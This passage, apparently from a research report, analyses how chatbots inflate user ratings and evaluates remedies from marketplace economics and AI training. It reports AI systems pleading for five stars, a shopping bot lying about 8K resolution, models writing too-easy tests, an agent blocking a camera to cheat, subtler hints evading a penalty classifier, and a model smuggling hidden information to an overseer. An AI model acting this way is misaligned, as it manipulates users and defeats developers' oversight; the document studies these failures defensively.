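- how often it validates the user without conditions
- how early the first validation comes
- how much it validates compared with asking questions or suggesting help
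- how closely its emotional language mirrors the user's
- whether it refuses to engage with a borderline request

A model with the predicted bias would score high on comfort when users are distressed but behave normally on neutral questions. A developer could use the same features to check whether a chatbot has begun to behave in ways that win users' favor. The developer could not tell from these features why it does so, since a company may have designed the chatbot to be comforting.

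Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tried the audit on real data, and their paper contains only a hypothesis, a protocol and a plan for a pilot. The prediction that tests the raters most directly is that their preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Checking it requires records that only the companies have.

The pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, a publicly available model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. GPT-4o, not human annotators, judged the new answer pairs used in that model's preference training. If the comforting style became stronger at that stage, the model might have learned it from GPT-4o, and the pilot wouldn't show where GPT-4o got it.

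## Remedies aimed at the reporter's strategy

A developer that finds its ratings are inflated can try to change how users decide what rating to give. It might hide who gave each rating, ask for ratings at a different time, reword the scale or pay users to rate honestly. Economists and online marketplaces have studied most of these remedies, though nearly always in settings where people rate other people.

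In the rating model, the user gives

r = q + ηa + (w₀ + βa)g/c

The first two terms are her own opinion of the work. The last is her shading, which depends on her leniency (in brackets), her stake g and her discomfort c. In the worked example, the work merits 3.0 stars, her own opinion is 3.3 and she gives 4.0. A remedy that only stops the shading therefore can't lower her rating below 3.3.

| Remedy | What it changes | Rating in the worked example |
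|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.0 |
| Anonymity or randomised response | Fear of exposure, which the formula leaves out | 4.0 |
| Asking a month later | Her opinion, if she has learned how good the work was | 3.7 |
| Halving the stake | g falls from 1 to 0.5 | 3.65 |
| A scale that makes shading twice as uncomfortable | c rises from 1 to 2 | 3.65 |
| A perfect payment for honesty | All shading stops | 3.3 |

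### Hiding who gave the rating

Anonymity helps a reporter who fears the consequences of having her rating traced to her. To model this, let f be the relief she gets from each extra star. Her rating becomes v + (wg + f)/c, where v is her own opinion and w her leniency. A user with f = 0.3 would give 4.3, and anonymity would lower that to 4.0. An attached user who fears nothing gives 4.0 whether or not her rating is anonymous.

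Fear of retaliation distorted ratings on eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers seem to have waited for the buyer's rating and then responded in kind, which gave unhappy buyers a reason to stay silent.

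The researchers compared two alternatives in a laboratory market, where 192 students traded for 60 rounds. In the blind system, buyer and seller rated each other without seeing the other's rating. In the other, the buyer could add a second rating that the seller couldn't answer. Buyers rated mediocre goods more harshly under both. The extra one-sided rating raised the market's efficiency (the share of possible gains from trade that people achieved) by 27%. The blind system's 16% increase was not statistically significant.

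eBay introduced one-sided ratings in 2007 and kept the old public ones. Sellers saw only averages, and only after receiving at least ten ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the worst possible hidden rating still rated the seller positively in public. This was prudent, because sellers retaliated in 46.8% of cases when such a buyer's public rating was negative, but in only 0.4% of cases when it was positive.

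Airbnb ran a randomised experiment on the same problem in 2014. In the treatment group, the site hid reviews until both guest and host had submitted theirs, or until two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that this reduced the five-star share of guests' ratings from 74% to 73% and raised the share of their reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings because they could no longer retaliate against a host's bad review.

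These effects are real but small. Fradkin and colleagues also found no reduction in adverse selection, which arises when guests can't tell good listings from bad ones before they book. Most of the three-quarters of guests who gave five stars were presumably satisfied or being kind. If they had done so mainly because they feared the host's review, hiding it should have made a much bigger difference.

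Some chatbot users may hesitate to give a low rating because they worry that a bot with a memory will be colder to them later, or because they feel awkward criticising it while they are still talking to it. Hiding the rating from the bot would help these users, but it would have no effect on those who give five stars because they want the bot to do well.

Randomised response hides the user's opinion even from whoever collects the answers. Survey researchers use it for embarrassing questions, such as whether someone takes drugs. Suppose each user privately tosses a coin before rating. If it lands heads, she answers honestly. If it lands tails, she tosses again and gives a thumbs-up for heads or a thumbs-down for tails. Nobody can hold a thumbs-down against her, because it may have come from the coin toss.

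The developer can still work out how many users approve. If π is the share who honestly approve and λ is the share of thumbs-up, then

λ = π/2 + 1/4

π = 2λ − 1/2

If 55% of the answers are thumbs-up, 60% of users approve. The developer needs about four times as many answers as with an ordinary button to get an equally precise estimate.

This method can make leniency more damaging, because the calculation that removes the effect of the coins also magnifies the effect of anyone who ignores them. Suppose one user in ten likes the bot so much that she ignores the coins and always presses thumbs-up, although these users actually approve of only 60% of its answers. The share of thumbs-up rises to 59.5%, and the developer estimates that 69% of users approve. With an ordinary button, the same users would have raised the figure only to 64%.

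### Private ratings and the wish not to do harm

The marketplace study closest to the attached user's case concerns employers who were reluctant to hurt a worker. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) used data from an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming. The platform revealed both sides' ratings together, so neither side could use its rating to retaliate. Even so, the share of contracts with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016.

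For part of this period, the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Among those who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars, but almost nobody gave a good rating in private and a bad one in public.

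In March 2015, the platform announced that it would start publishing each worker's average private score, updating it only after five new ratings so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise immediately, even though this anonymity should have kept employers candid if they had been kind in public only because they feared angry workers. The scores were 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale than predicted from employers' written comments, and the gap kept growing.

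Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage workers' prospects. The platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no control group. They acknowledge that workers may instead have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered. In the rating model, both explanations amount to a higher stake. Employers who had been honest when their scores had no consequences became more generous once the scores had consequences, even though nobody could trace a score to them.

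This suggests that private ratings work because they have no consequences, whereas a chatbot's ratings usually do. The employers' private scores were originally hidden from the people deciding whom to hire. A chatbot's developer reads the ratings and decides which version to keep, so a user attached to one version has just as much reason to inflate a rating marked "private".

Written comments may be more useful, because they are harder to turn into a score. The researchers trained a program to predict stars from comments written early in the platform's history, then applied it to later ones. For 2016, the program predicted an average of 4.25 stars from the comments, but employers were giving 4.86. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the rise in ratings to lower standards and the rest to better work. A user who likes an AI system might similarly give it five stars but write that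 she had to redo the opening paragraph. But language models can now score millions of comments, and users who know this may start to word theirs strategically too.

Inflated ratings may do little harm if the people who read them know how to interpret them. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) used eBay data and a survey to fit a model of how buyers learn. They estimate that after 25 transactions, buyers can correctly predict a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. This is reassuring where the bias is stable and readers have learned to allow for it, but a developer comparing a bot that courts its users with one that doesn't can't rely on either condition.

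### Lowering the stake

The employers rated more generously once their scores began to matter, so the developer could try to make ratings matter less. In the model, this is the most thorough practical remedy, because g multiplies both the user's own leniency and the leniency that the system encourages.

The stake may not have to fall to zero for the user to report honestly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that lying lowers her satisfaction by a fixed 0.1 units. With a leniency of 0.7, she gains (0.7g)²/2 from shading. This gain is less than 0.1 when g is below about 0.64, so she reports honestly.

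A developer can give users less reason to inflate ratings by keeping ratings out of training, as Anthropic does with its Claude Code survey, or by promising not to use them to decide whether a system stays in service. The developer could still use the ratings to find out which kinds of letter the bot writes badly. The promise has to be true and users have to believe it, which may be difficult if the bot keeps hinting otherwise. Even if they believe it, users who give five stars as thanks will still do so.

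A developer cannot reduce users' incentive to inflate their ratings by announcing that it will use only one rating in ten, chosen at random. If it averages 100 ratings instead of 1,000, each user's rating is a tenth as likely to count but has ten times the effect if it does, so the user's expected influence on the average is unchanged.

Lowering the stake also has a drawback, because people collect ratings in order to act on them. Filippas and colleagues see an inherent tension between ratings that have consequences and ratings that are informative, and they model how the two interact. In one example, half the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. A successful job is worth 1. Employers see only a worker's latest rating, which is good or bad, and pay what they expect the worker to be worth.

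| | Wage after a good rating | Wage after a bad rating | Cost of a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every employer reports failures honestly | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Almost no employer reports failures | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

When almost everyone gets a good rating, the next employer learns nothing from it, so losing it harms the worker less. When employers rate honestly, a good rating is worth having and a bad one does twice as much harm, which makes an honest bad rating more painful to give. A developer could run into the same problem if it made its ratings more reliable and then gave them more weight in its decisions. Users who were fond of the AI system and noticed the change would have a larger stake in the ratings they gave.

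### Asking later

Delay can mean publishing ratings later, as Airbnb did, or asking for them later. Asking later gives the user time to find out how good the work was. The traveller with the false booking confirmation, for example, finds out at the airport.

Delaying the rating helps less with the attached user. Suppose that a month after the bot writes her letter, the landlord turns her down and points out what was missing. Her opinion of the letter falls from 3.3 to 3.0. But she has talked to the bot every evening that month, so her leniency is still 0.7 and she rates the letter 3.7. The delay has corrected the inflation she sincerely believed but left all of the misreporting. It works mainly by giving her new information, rather than by letting her feelings cool.

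A user's feelings might cool if she spent a month away from the bot, but a developer can't reasonably ask that of a customer. A late survey also misses users who have already left, which can raise the average rating even as individual users become better informed.

### Scales with a fixed meaning

A verbally anchored scale describes each level in words. For a letter, five stars might mean "I could send this unchanged" and three might mean "I had to rewrite parts of it". A fond user can tell herself that five unlabelled stars mean "thank you", but to inflate a labelled rating she has to choose a statement she knows is false. This raises c in the model.

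Holtz and Fradkin suggest that platforms could slow inflation by changing the wording of the review form. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested this idea in a randomised trial on an online labour market. They added a question to the feedback form and varied its wording and answer options. Several versions used descriptive phrases, most of them favourable, which gave employers more ways to distinguish good from excellent work. Ratings on these scales were much more informative about workers' quality than the platform's usual inflated ratings.

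A finer rating scale can also help. eBay's new ratings had five levels instead of three, so Bolton and colleagues checked whether the extra levels explained the improvement in their laboratory market. They converted the five levels back to three and found that the extra levels and the protection from retaliation each made the ratings more informative.

Labels may become less informative over time. On the labour market, employers who called a worker "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 but 2.4 in 2015. The word had kept more of its meaning than the stars had, but written praise also showed signs of inflation. Filippas and colleagues expect that adding a higher top score or more categories would help only temporarily.

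The choice of label matters more when the user is attached to the bot. She may choose "The best letter anyone has written for me" out of affection, and may even believe it. "I sent it without changes" leaves less room for kindness because it describes something she did. But neither label removes the bot's influence on her opinion. If the bot has convinced her that the letter is ready, she will send it unchanged and truthfully choose the top answer.

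### The Bayesian truth serum

Payment might succeed where wording doesn't, but the effect depends on what the developer pays for. Airbnb offered some guests who hadn't yet reviewed their stay a $25 coupon for writing a review, whatever it said. According to Holtz and Fradkin, the share of five-star ratings fell by eight percentage points because the guests who had stayed silent were less enthusiastic. A chatbot developer could use a similar reward to reduce the influence of attached users, who in the earlier example were 10% of users but supplied 53% of the ratings. If the reward tripled other users' response rate and didn't change that of attached users, the attached users' share of ratings would fall to 27%. But each attached user's rating would be as lenient as before.

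Paying for honest ratings is harder, because only the user knows whether she is being honest. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that needs no independent check of the answer. It asks each person two questions, which here might be whether the letter was good or poor and what percentage of other users will give each answer.

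The first part of the payment is an information score, which is the same for everyone who gave the same answer:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, an average found by multiplying n numbers together and taking the nth root. Suppose users predict that 70% will answer "good" and 80% do. Each person who answered "good" scores ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.13. The 20% who answered "poor", against a prediction of 30%, each score ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.41. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, whether or not most people gave them. If 60% had answered "good", that answer would have scored −0.15 despite being the majority answer.

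The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicts the shares exactly and negative for everyone else. A prediction of 70% and 30% when the result is 80% and 20% scores about −0.03. The information score depends on people taking the second question seriously, and this penalty gives them a reason to.

Users do best by answering honestly because each user's experience is evidence about other users' experiences. Suppose a bot is equally likely to be a strong writer, whose letters 90% of users find good, or a weak one, whose letters 50% find good. A user who got a good letter has some reason to think the bot is strong, and by Bayes' rule she should expect 76% of users to answer "good". A user who got a poor letter should expect 57%. Each therefore expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average user will predict.

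| The user's honest opinion | Expected score if she answers "good" | Expected score if she answers "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| Poor | −0.19 | 0.20 |

These figures assume that everyone else answers truthfully, as does Prelec's result that honesty is a person's best choice in a large group. This may be a reasonable approximation for independent strangers rating a film, but it is much less reasonable when a single system has talked to all the raters.

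Suppose that, in the result where 80% of users answered "good" and users had predicted 70%, only 60% really thought the letters were good. The other 20% answered "good" because the bot had made them fond of it. If everyone had answered honestly, 40% would have answered "poor", more than the predicted 30%, and that answer would have scored 0.29. Because of the lenient users, it scores −0.41 instead. A user who honestly answers "poor" therefore loses money, while the lenient users each earn 0.13.

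The damage is greatest when users don't realise that the bot treats everyone the same way. A user who thinks its affection is meant for her alone won't allow for it when she predicts how other users will answer. Once users realise, the reward for honesty can disappear. If they expect 95% to answer "good" and 95% do, both answers score zero, because each is as common as predicted.

### Peer prediction

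Peer prediction is a slightly different scheme that asks users only for their rating. The developer pairs each user with another who received similar work, turns the first user's rating into a forecast of her partner's, and pays her according to how good the forecast was. In the example of the strong and weak writers, a rating of "good" becomes a forecast of a 76% chance that the partner will say "good", and a rating of "poor" becomes a forecast of a 57% chance. The forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the partner's actual rating. These scores are always negative, so the developer adds a constant to make the payments positive.

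If the partner reports honestly, the user's best strategy is to do the same. A user who thinks the letter is poor expects a score of −0.68 if she says so and −0.77 if she claims it is good.

But the scheme has uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of their opinion and nobody gains by switching. If everyone says "good", each user scores ln(0.76), or about −0.28, while a user who switches to "poor" scores −0.57. Always saying "good" also scores higher than honesty, since honest users expect −0.55 or −0.68, depending on their opinion.

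Strangers might find it hard to settle on such an arrangement because they would all have to choose the same answer without talking to one another. A chatbot that asks everyone for a thumbs-up solves this problem. Each user only needs to guess that others have seen the same request and that some will go along with it. This can happen even if users don't like the bot or want to deceive the developer.

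The developer can remove the incentive to give the same answer every time by paying two users only to the extent that their ratings of the same work agree more than their ratings of unrelated work. But users can still earn the payment by agreeing on something other than quality. If the bot pleads hardest after its worst letters and users respond to the pleading, their ratings will agree letter by letter.

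Bolton and colleagues noticed a related gap in a 2005 peer-prediction scheme by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser when they looked for ways to repair eBay's ratings. Under the scheme, honest feedback is an equilibrium as long as nothing else distorts it. The scheme did not deal with buyers and sellers who respond to each other's ratings, which was eBay's problem. Reporter–system collusion is another distortion that the scheme assumes away.

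Methods that weight users instead of paying them share this weakness. In *Rating through Voting*, Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012) start with one vote per person, give more weight to people who often vote with the majority, recount, and repeat until the result settles. The method resists groups who collude on a few products, because their votes on other products reveal them. They argue that manipulating such a measure would require changing the sentiment of the whole community, which might be intractable with millions of users.

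A popular chatbot talks to the whole community every day. Suppose 70 users give one of its letters five stars out of affection and 30 give it an honest three, for an average of 4.4. If the method had only these ratings, one round of reweighting would give the lenient users 93% of the weight and raise the average to about 4.9. Further rounds would bring it close to five. A longer record wouldn't help if the same users were lenient about all the bot's letters, because the method would treat the honest minority as unreliable every time.

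### An honest opinion of flattering work

Even if one of these schemes made every user report exactly what she thought, the courted user would still give 3.3 stars to a letter that merits 3.0, because that is her sincere opinion of it.

This might still be enough for the developer to make the right decision. In the earlier comparison, a version that courted its users beat one that wrote better letters, 4.0 to 3.7. With honest users, the courting version loses, 3.3 to 3.5. But if courting improved users' opinions by 0.6 stars instead of 0.3, it would win again, 3.6 to 3.5, even though every rating was sincere. The worse version gets higher honest ratings whenever courting improves users' opinions of it by more than the difference in merit.

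Training on honest ratings could also increase the bot's influence on users' sincere opinions. If pleading for five stars no longer raises the score, training will stop rewarding it, but will still reward the bot for praising its own draft or telling the user how well she explained the problem. The developer would see the pleas disappear from the transcripts while users' sincere opinions drifted further from the quality of the letters.

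## Remedies aimed at the system's influence

Even a user who reports honestly may hold an opinion that the system has talked her into. A developer can instead try to stop training from rewarding that influence. In the worked example, if this succeeds completely, the user's rating falls from 4.0 stars to 3.2, and the only remaining inflation comes from her own leniency. If she is already attached to the system, her rating falls only to 3.7, because the leniency she has acquired remains after the system stops trying to win her over.

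### From the reply to the rating

A system's reply can affect a user's rating by changing her opinion of the work, her fondness for the system, or her belief about what the rating will do. If she asked for a letter, a better letter improves her opinion of the work, but so does the system's praise for its own draft. An affectionate remark makes her fonder of the system, and a warning about shutdown gives her a greater stake in the rating.

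Serving the user well and courting the user both improve the user's opinion. If a developer gave the system no credit for that improvement, it would have no incentive to write better letters. Withholding credit only for fondness has a similar problem, because people also grow fond of systems that help them. A user may give five stars to a bot's poor eleventh letter out of goodwill earned by ten good ones.

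### Leaving ratings out of training

The simplest remedy is to train the system on something other than user ratings, such as annotators' judgements or whether code runs, and use ratings only to look for problems. The system then earns no reward when a user who is fond of it rates it generously. Anthropic already keeps its Claude Code ratings out of training. Developers also have to stop using ratings to choose between versions, or A/B tests will still favour a version that happens to ingratiate itself with users.

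Whatever replaces user ratings may have the same weakness. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a language model instead of real users. The model played the customer and judged each conversation as soon as it ended. As training went on, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose, but the value of the purchases fell until customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. The simulated customer had no bond with the chatbot that would make it lenient, so the inflated ratings came from manipulation alone. The result still shows that a judge who sees only the conversation can reward a pleasing lie, even if the judge isn't a user.

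A developer who wants to keep the ratings could label them by how easily the rater is swayed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets up a small version of this, in which a model checks a user's sums. Training rewards the model more for agreeing when a label describes the evaluator as suggestible, and the developer then deploys it under a label describing a strict evaluator. The developer hopes the model will have learned to flatter only under the first label. With real users, a model could ignore the label and judge how easily the user is swayed from the conversation itself, which the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to do.

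Leaving ratings out of training does not change the ratings themselves. If the bot is already warm, the user still gives it a 4.0, which misleads anyone who reads the average. The developer also loses information that only users have, such as whether the letter suited this landlord.

### Penalising requests for a good rating

A more targeted remedy keeps the ratings but penalises solicitation. During training, a classifier checks each reply and lowers its reward if the reply asks for a good rating. This would build the published guidelines against such requests into the reward. A limited search found no test of such a penalty, but invented numbers can illustrate the main difficulty.

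Suppose an open plea raises the rating by 0.8 stars and a hint raises it by 0.5. The classifier catches 90% of pleas but only 30% of hints, and the penalty is one star. A plea then loses 0.1 stars on average, while a hint still gains 0.2. Training replaces the pleas with hints, much as the veto in the booking simulations replaced lies with subtler discouragement. The penalty has to exceed 1.67 stars to deter hints as well. If the classifier wrongly flags one in ten ordinary friendly replies, those replies lose about 0.17 stars on average at that level, and training will discourage friendliness too.

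The closest published work concerns agreement with users' false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of training, which raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is that each reply y has probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

Here π₀ is the reply's probability before training, r is its reward, and β is the strength of training. A habit becomes more common if it is over-represented among the replies this formula favours.

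Suppose 10% of a bot's replies contain a hint about ratings, and the hint always adds one point of reward. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a hint by e, or about 2.7, and the share rises to 23%. Subtracting exactly one point from replies with hints would keep the share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreement, which stops it from rising above its original level and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. The penalty isn't designed to remove agreement that was already there, and some sycophancy seems to arise before preference training.

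Their analysis also shows that stronger training can reverse the effect of weaker training when a few replies earn very high rewards, so small-scale tests may mislead developers. Suppose nine hints in ten are clumsy and score half a point below a plain reply, while the tenth is charming and scores three points above. Hints score worse on average, and gentle training (β = 0.1) makes them slightly rarer. With β = 1, the charming hints' high scores outweigh the clumsy ones' low scores, and the odds of a hint rise by a factor of about 2.6. In the researchers' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and the trained models' behaviour drifted in every set-up.

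Warmth is harder to penalise than a hint because no particular sentence contains it. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a reward model depends on qualities like this. The method rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its tone, length and formatting while keeping the content, then checks how much the answer's lead over the rejected one changes. If a warm letter leads a plain one by 0.8 points and its neutral rewrite trails the plain one by 0.1, the warm letter's lead came from its tone, length or formatting.

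This would suit the letter to the landlord but not the conversation about the sister, where removing the warmth would also remove much of the content. When no valid rewrite exists, the method records a sensitivity of zero. A developer could misread that zero to mean that warmth had no effect in the conversations where it probably matters most.

A willing user can also inflate her rating without being asked. She might tell the bot that she'll give it five stars whatever it writes. The bot didn't ask, so no penalty applies, but her rating of a three-star letter is still two stars too high.

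### Giving no credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, focus on the user's state instead of the system's words. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its ideal state is hard to specify, as with a person's political beliefs. They train the agent so that it has nothing to gain from changing those beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

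The designer first chooses which part of the environment to treat as delicate, then estimates how that part would have turned out if the agent had followed some default behaviour. Training calculates the reward as if it had turned out that way. The agent still gets credit for effects that reach the reward by other routes, so the objective is called path-specific.

The table applies this to the worked example. It compares a bot that courts the user with one that writes a better letter.

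| What the bot does | Ordinary rating | With leniency held at 0.2 | With her opinion of the letter held fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain manner, three-star letter | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Courts her, three-star letter | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Plain manner, 3.5-star letter | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Under ordinary ratings, courtship earns more than a better letter. With leniency held fixed, the better letter earns more, although courtship still earns 0.3 because it improves her opinion. Holding her opinion fixed as well removes that gain, but then the better letter earns nothing either. The method can therefore remove the reward for leniency, but it can't remove the reward for manipulating her opinion without also removing the reward for a better letter, unless the developer can tell which part of her opinion came from reading the letter.

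A toy experiment shows what the method does with a state that has already changed. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path and collects 1. But if the person has already ended up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

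The system has no incentive to make an attached user fonder of it, but it can still exploit the fondness she already has. If her leniency is already 0.7 and her stake is 0.4, convincing her that her rating will decide what happens to the bot adds about 0.4 stars. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat her stake as delicate too.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to users, whose interests shift towards whatever they see. Treating those interests as delicate slowed the shift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to the training time. Users' loyalty, meaning how readily they came back, changed as much as before. The researchers had deliberately left loyalty unprotected because they considered it fine to earn it through good service. A developer worried about collusion would have to treat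 loyalty as delicate too, since it is one of the things that inflates ratings.

Interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't stop the system from changing them as a side effect, and a bot with no incentive to win users over may still be warm by default. The method is also harder to apply when an effect takes more than one step, because experiments alone can't isolate the part that runs through the user. The developer then needs a simulation or extra assumptions. A limited search found no test of the method on language models.

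### Rewarding one step at a time

Training normally gives an action credit for later rewards, so it can teach a companion bot to show affection that may be rewarded only months later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Each action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

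Suppose an affectionate remark distracts from tonight's letter and lowers the user's rating by 0.1 stars, but makes her fonder of the system and adds 0.02 stars to each of her next 30 ratings. Ordinary training credits the remark with a net gain of 0.5 stars. Under MONA, the remark is credited only with the 0.1-star loss, so training eliminates it unless the overseer thinks affection is useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, which made poor code look good. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by hidden tests.

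Another experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the difference between ordinary and MONA agents using the original team's released results for a neural network agent. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

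That overseer had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with models trained on examples to judge which actions deserved approval. With the best of these models, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, and Heath thinks the agents were undertrained. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer can produce an agent that is both honest and useful.

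Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply. It wouldn't stop a bot from saying it hopes for five stars just before the rating box appears, because the plea and its reward belong to the same step. It also wouldn't have stopped the affectionate remark that spread from 1% to 71% of drafts in the earlier example, because the remark raised the ratings of the drafts that contained it. If such a remark pleases the user even slightly in the moment, training keeps it, and her fondness still builds up.

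MONA leaves the system with a reason to sway whoever gives the approval. The overseer has to be someone other than an attached user, who might sincerely judge that more affection would be good for the relationship. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it can reduce performance and developers can still find and fix most reward hacking by other means.

### Penalising drift from a baseline

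A developer can also measure how much the system changes people and penalise large changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with simulated users of a recommendation feed. The researchers trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three scores for each recommendation: one based on the user's current preferences, one on her initial preferences, and one on the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations.

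| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At that moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender steered users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Users engaged with its recommendations, but these were worthless by their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced momentary engagement by about 30%. A short-sighted recommender with no penalty shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less.

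These results came from training with direct access to the simulated users. Training on the learned model of those users worked nearly as well, with a summed score of 15.5 compared with 16.1. But the researchers had chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation, and real people's preferences are more complicated.

The developer of a companion bot could score a letter by the rating the user would have given it before she knew the bot, or after months with a plainer bot of equal ability. This would remove the reward for making her more lenient. But it requires a model that can predict her ratings in circumstances nobody has observed.

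Such models have improved but are still rough. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned simulator of users as a source of reward. The simulator's largest category of errors, at 48%, came from choices that were inherently random or depended on context it couldn't see. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the simulator predicted much less interest in similar items. That is sensible if past ratings are honest. But if a fond user gave those five stars out of kindness, the simulator would still treat them as evidence of interest, and her leniency would carry over into the reward.

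Using a user's initial preferences as the baseline causes trouble if the user is already attached. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would score the first one −100, but once convinced he would score each further one +100. After three steps the total is positive, so a system that maximises his momentary scores will convert him. Scoring by his initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out unconvinced, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule will try to keep him one.

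If a developer introduces the penalty for changing users when a user's leniency is already 0.7, her attachment becomes the baseline. A plainer bot that let her fondness fade would lose points for changing her. A baseline from before she used the bot avoids this, but the developer may have no record of her from that time.

### Rating after the consequences are known

The shopping chatbots in the study by Liang and colleagues learned to mislead because the simulated customer gave feedback before finding out what she had bought. In the researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer decides what to buy after the conversation, and a language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. The customer gives feedback only after learning the outcome. Since the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed,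 the chatbot gains nothing by making false promises.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. The researchers scored value to the customer as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, reaching 1 at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
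|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, so a developer who relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

These participants were strangers to the chatbot and had no reason to protect it, so the study concerns manipulation rather than collusion. An attached user would stay lenient, as she does when the developer simply asks her a month later. A simulated evaluator might do better because it hasn't spent months talking to the bot. If it judges the letter by the outcome, it may give an honest rating of three. It loses that advantage if the developer trains it to imitate fond users' ratings.

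Rating in hindsight also requires an outcome to judge by. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a lonely user's pleasant evening with her chatbot may have no consequence that would show how good it was.

Outcomes, where they exist, can also mislead. People who learn how a decision turned out tend to reinterpret how strong the evidence was beforehand, according to research cited in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026). A user whose landlord refuses a good letter may decide that it was always weak. In that paper, an AI agent records its claims and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. Evaluators could similarly write down their opinion of the letter before they learn what the landlord said.

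MONA's developers have a deeper objection, since their method forbids the overseer from seeing consequences. In one experiment, they based approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the task, and the system learned to pass that model hidden information that raised the reward. They argue that foresight combined with better oversight will be safer for future systems that outperform people. Hindsight seems the better choice for a shopping chatbot, where the main danger is a false claim that the purchase will soon expose, but their objection is stronger for a companion bot that could arrange outcomes over months.

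### What it costs to penalise warmth

People who use companion bots usually want them to be warm. If training penalised everything that made users fonder of a bot, it would become worse at providing that warmth. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for instance, people found the friendlier versions more engaging. The penalised recommender also lost engagement, perhaps partly because it stopped offering some things its users were right to enjoy.

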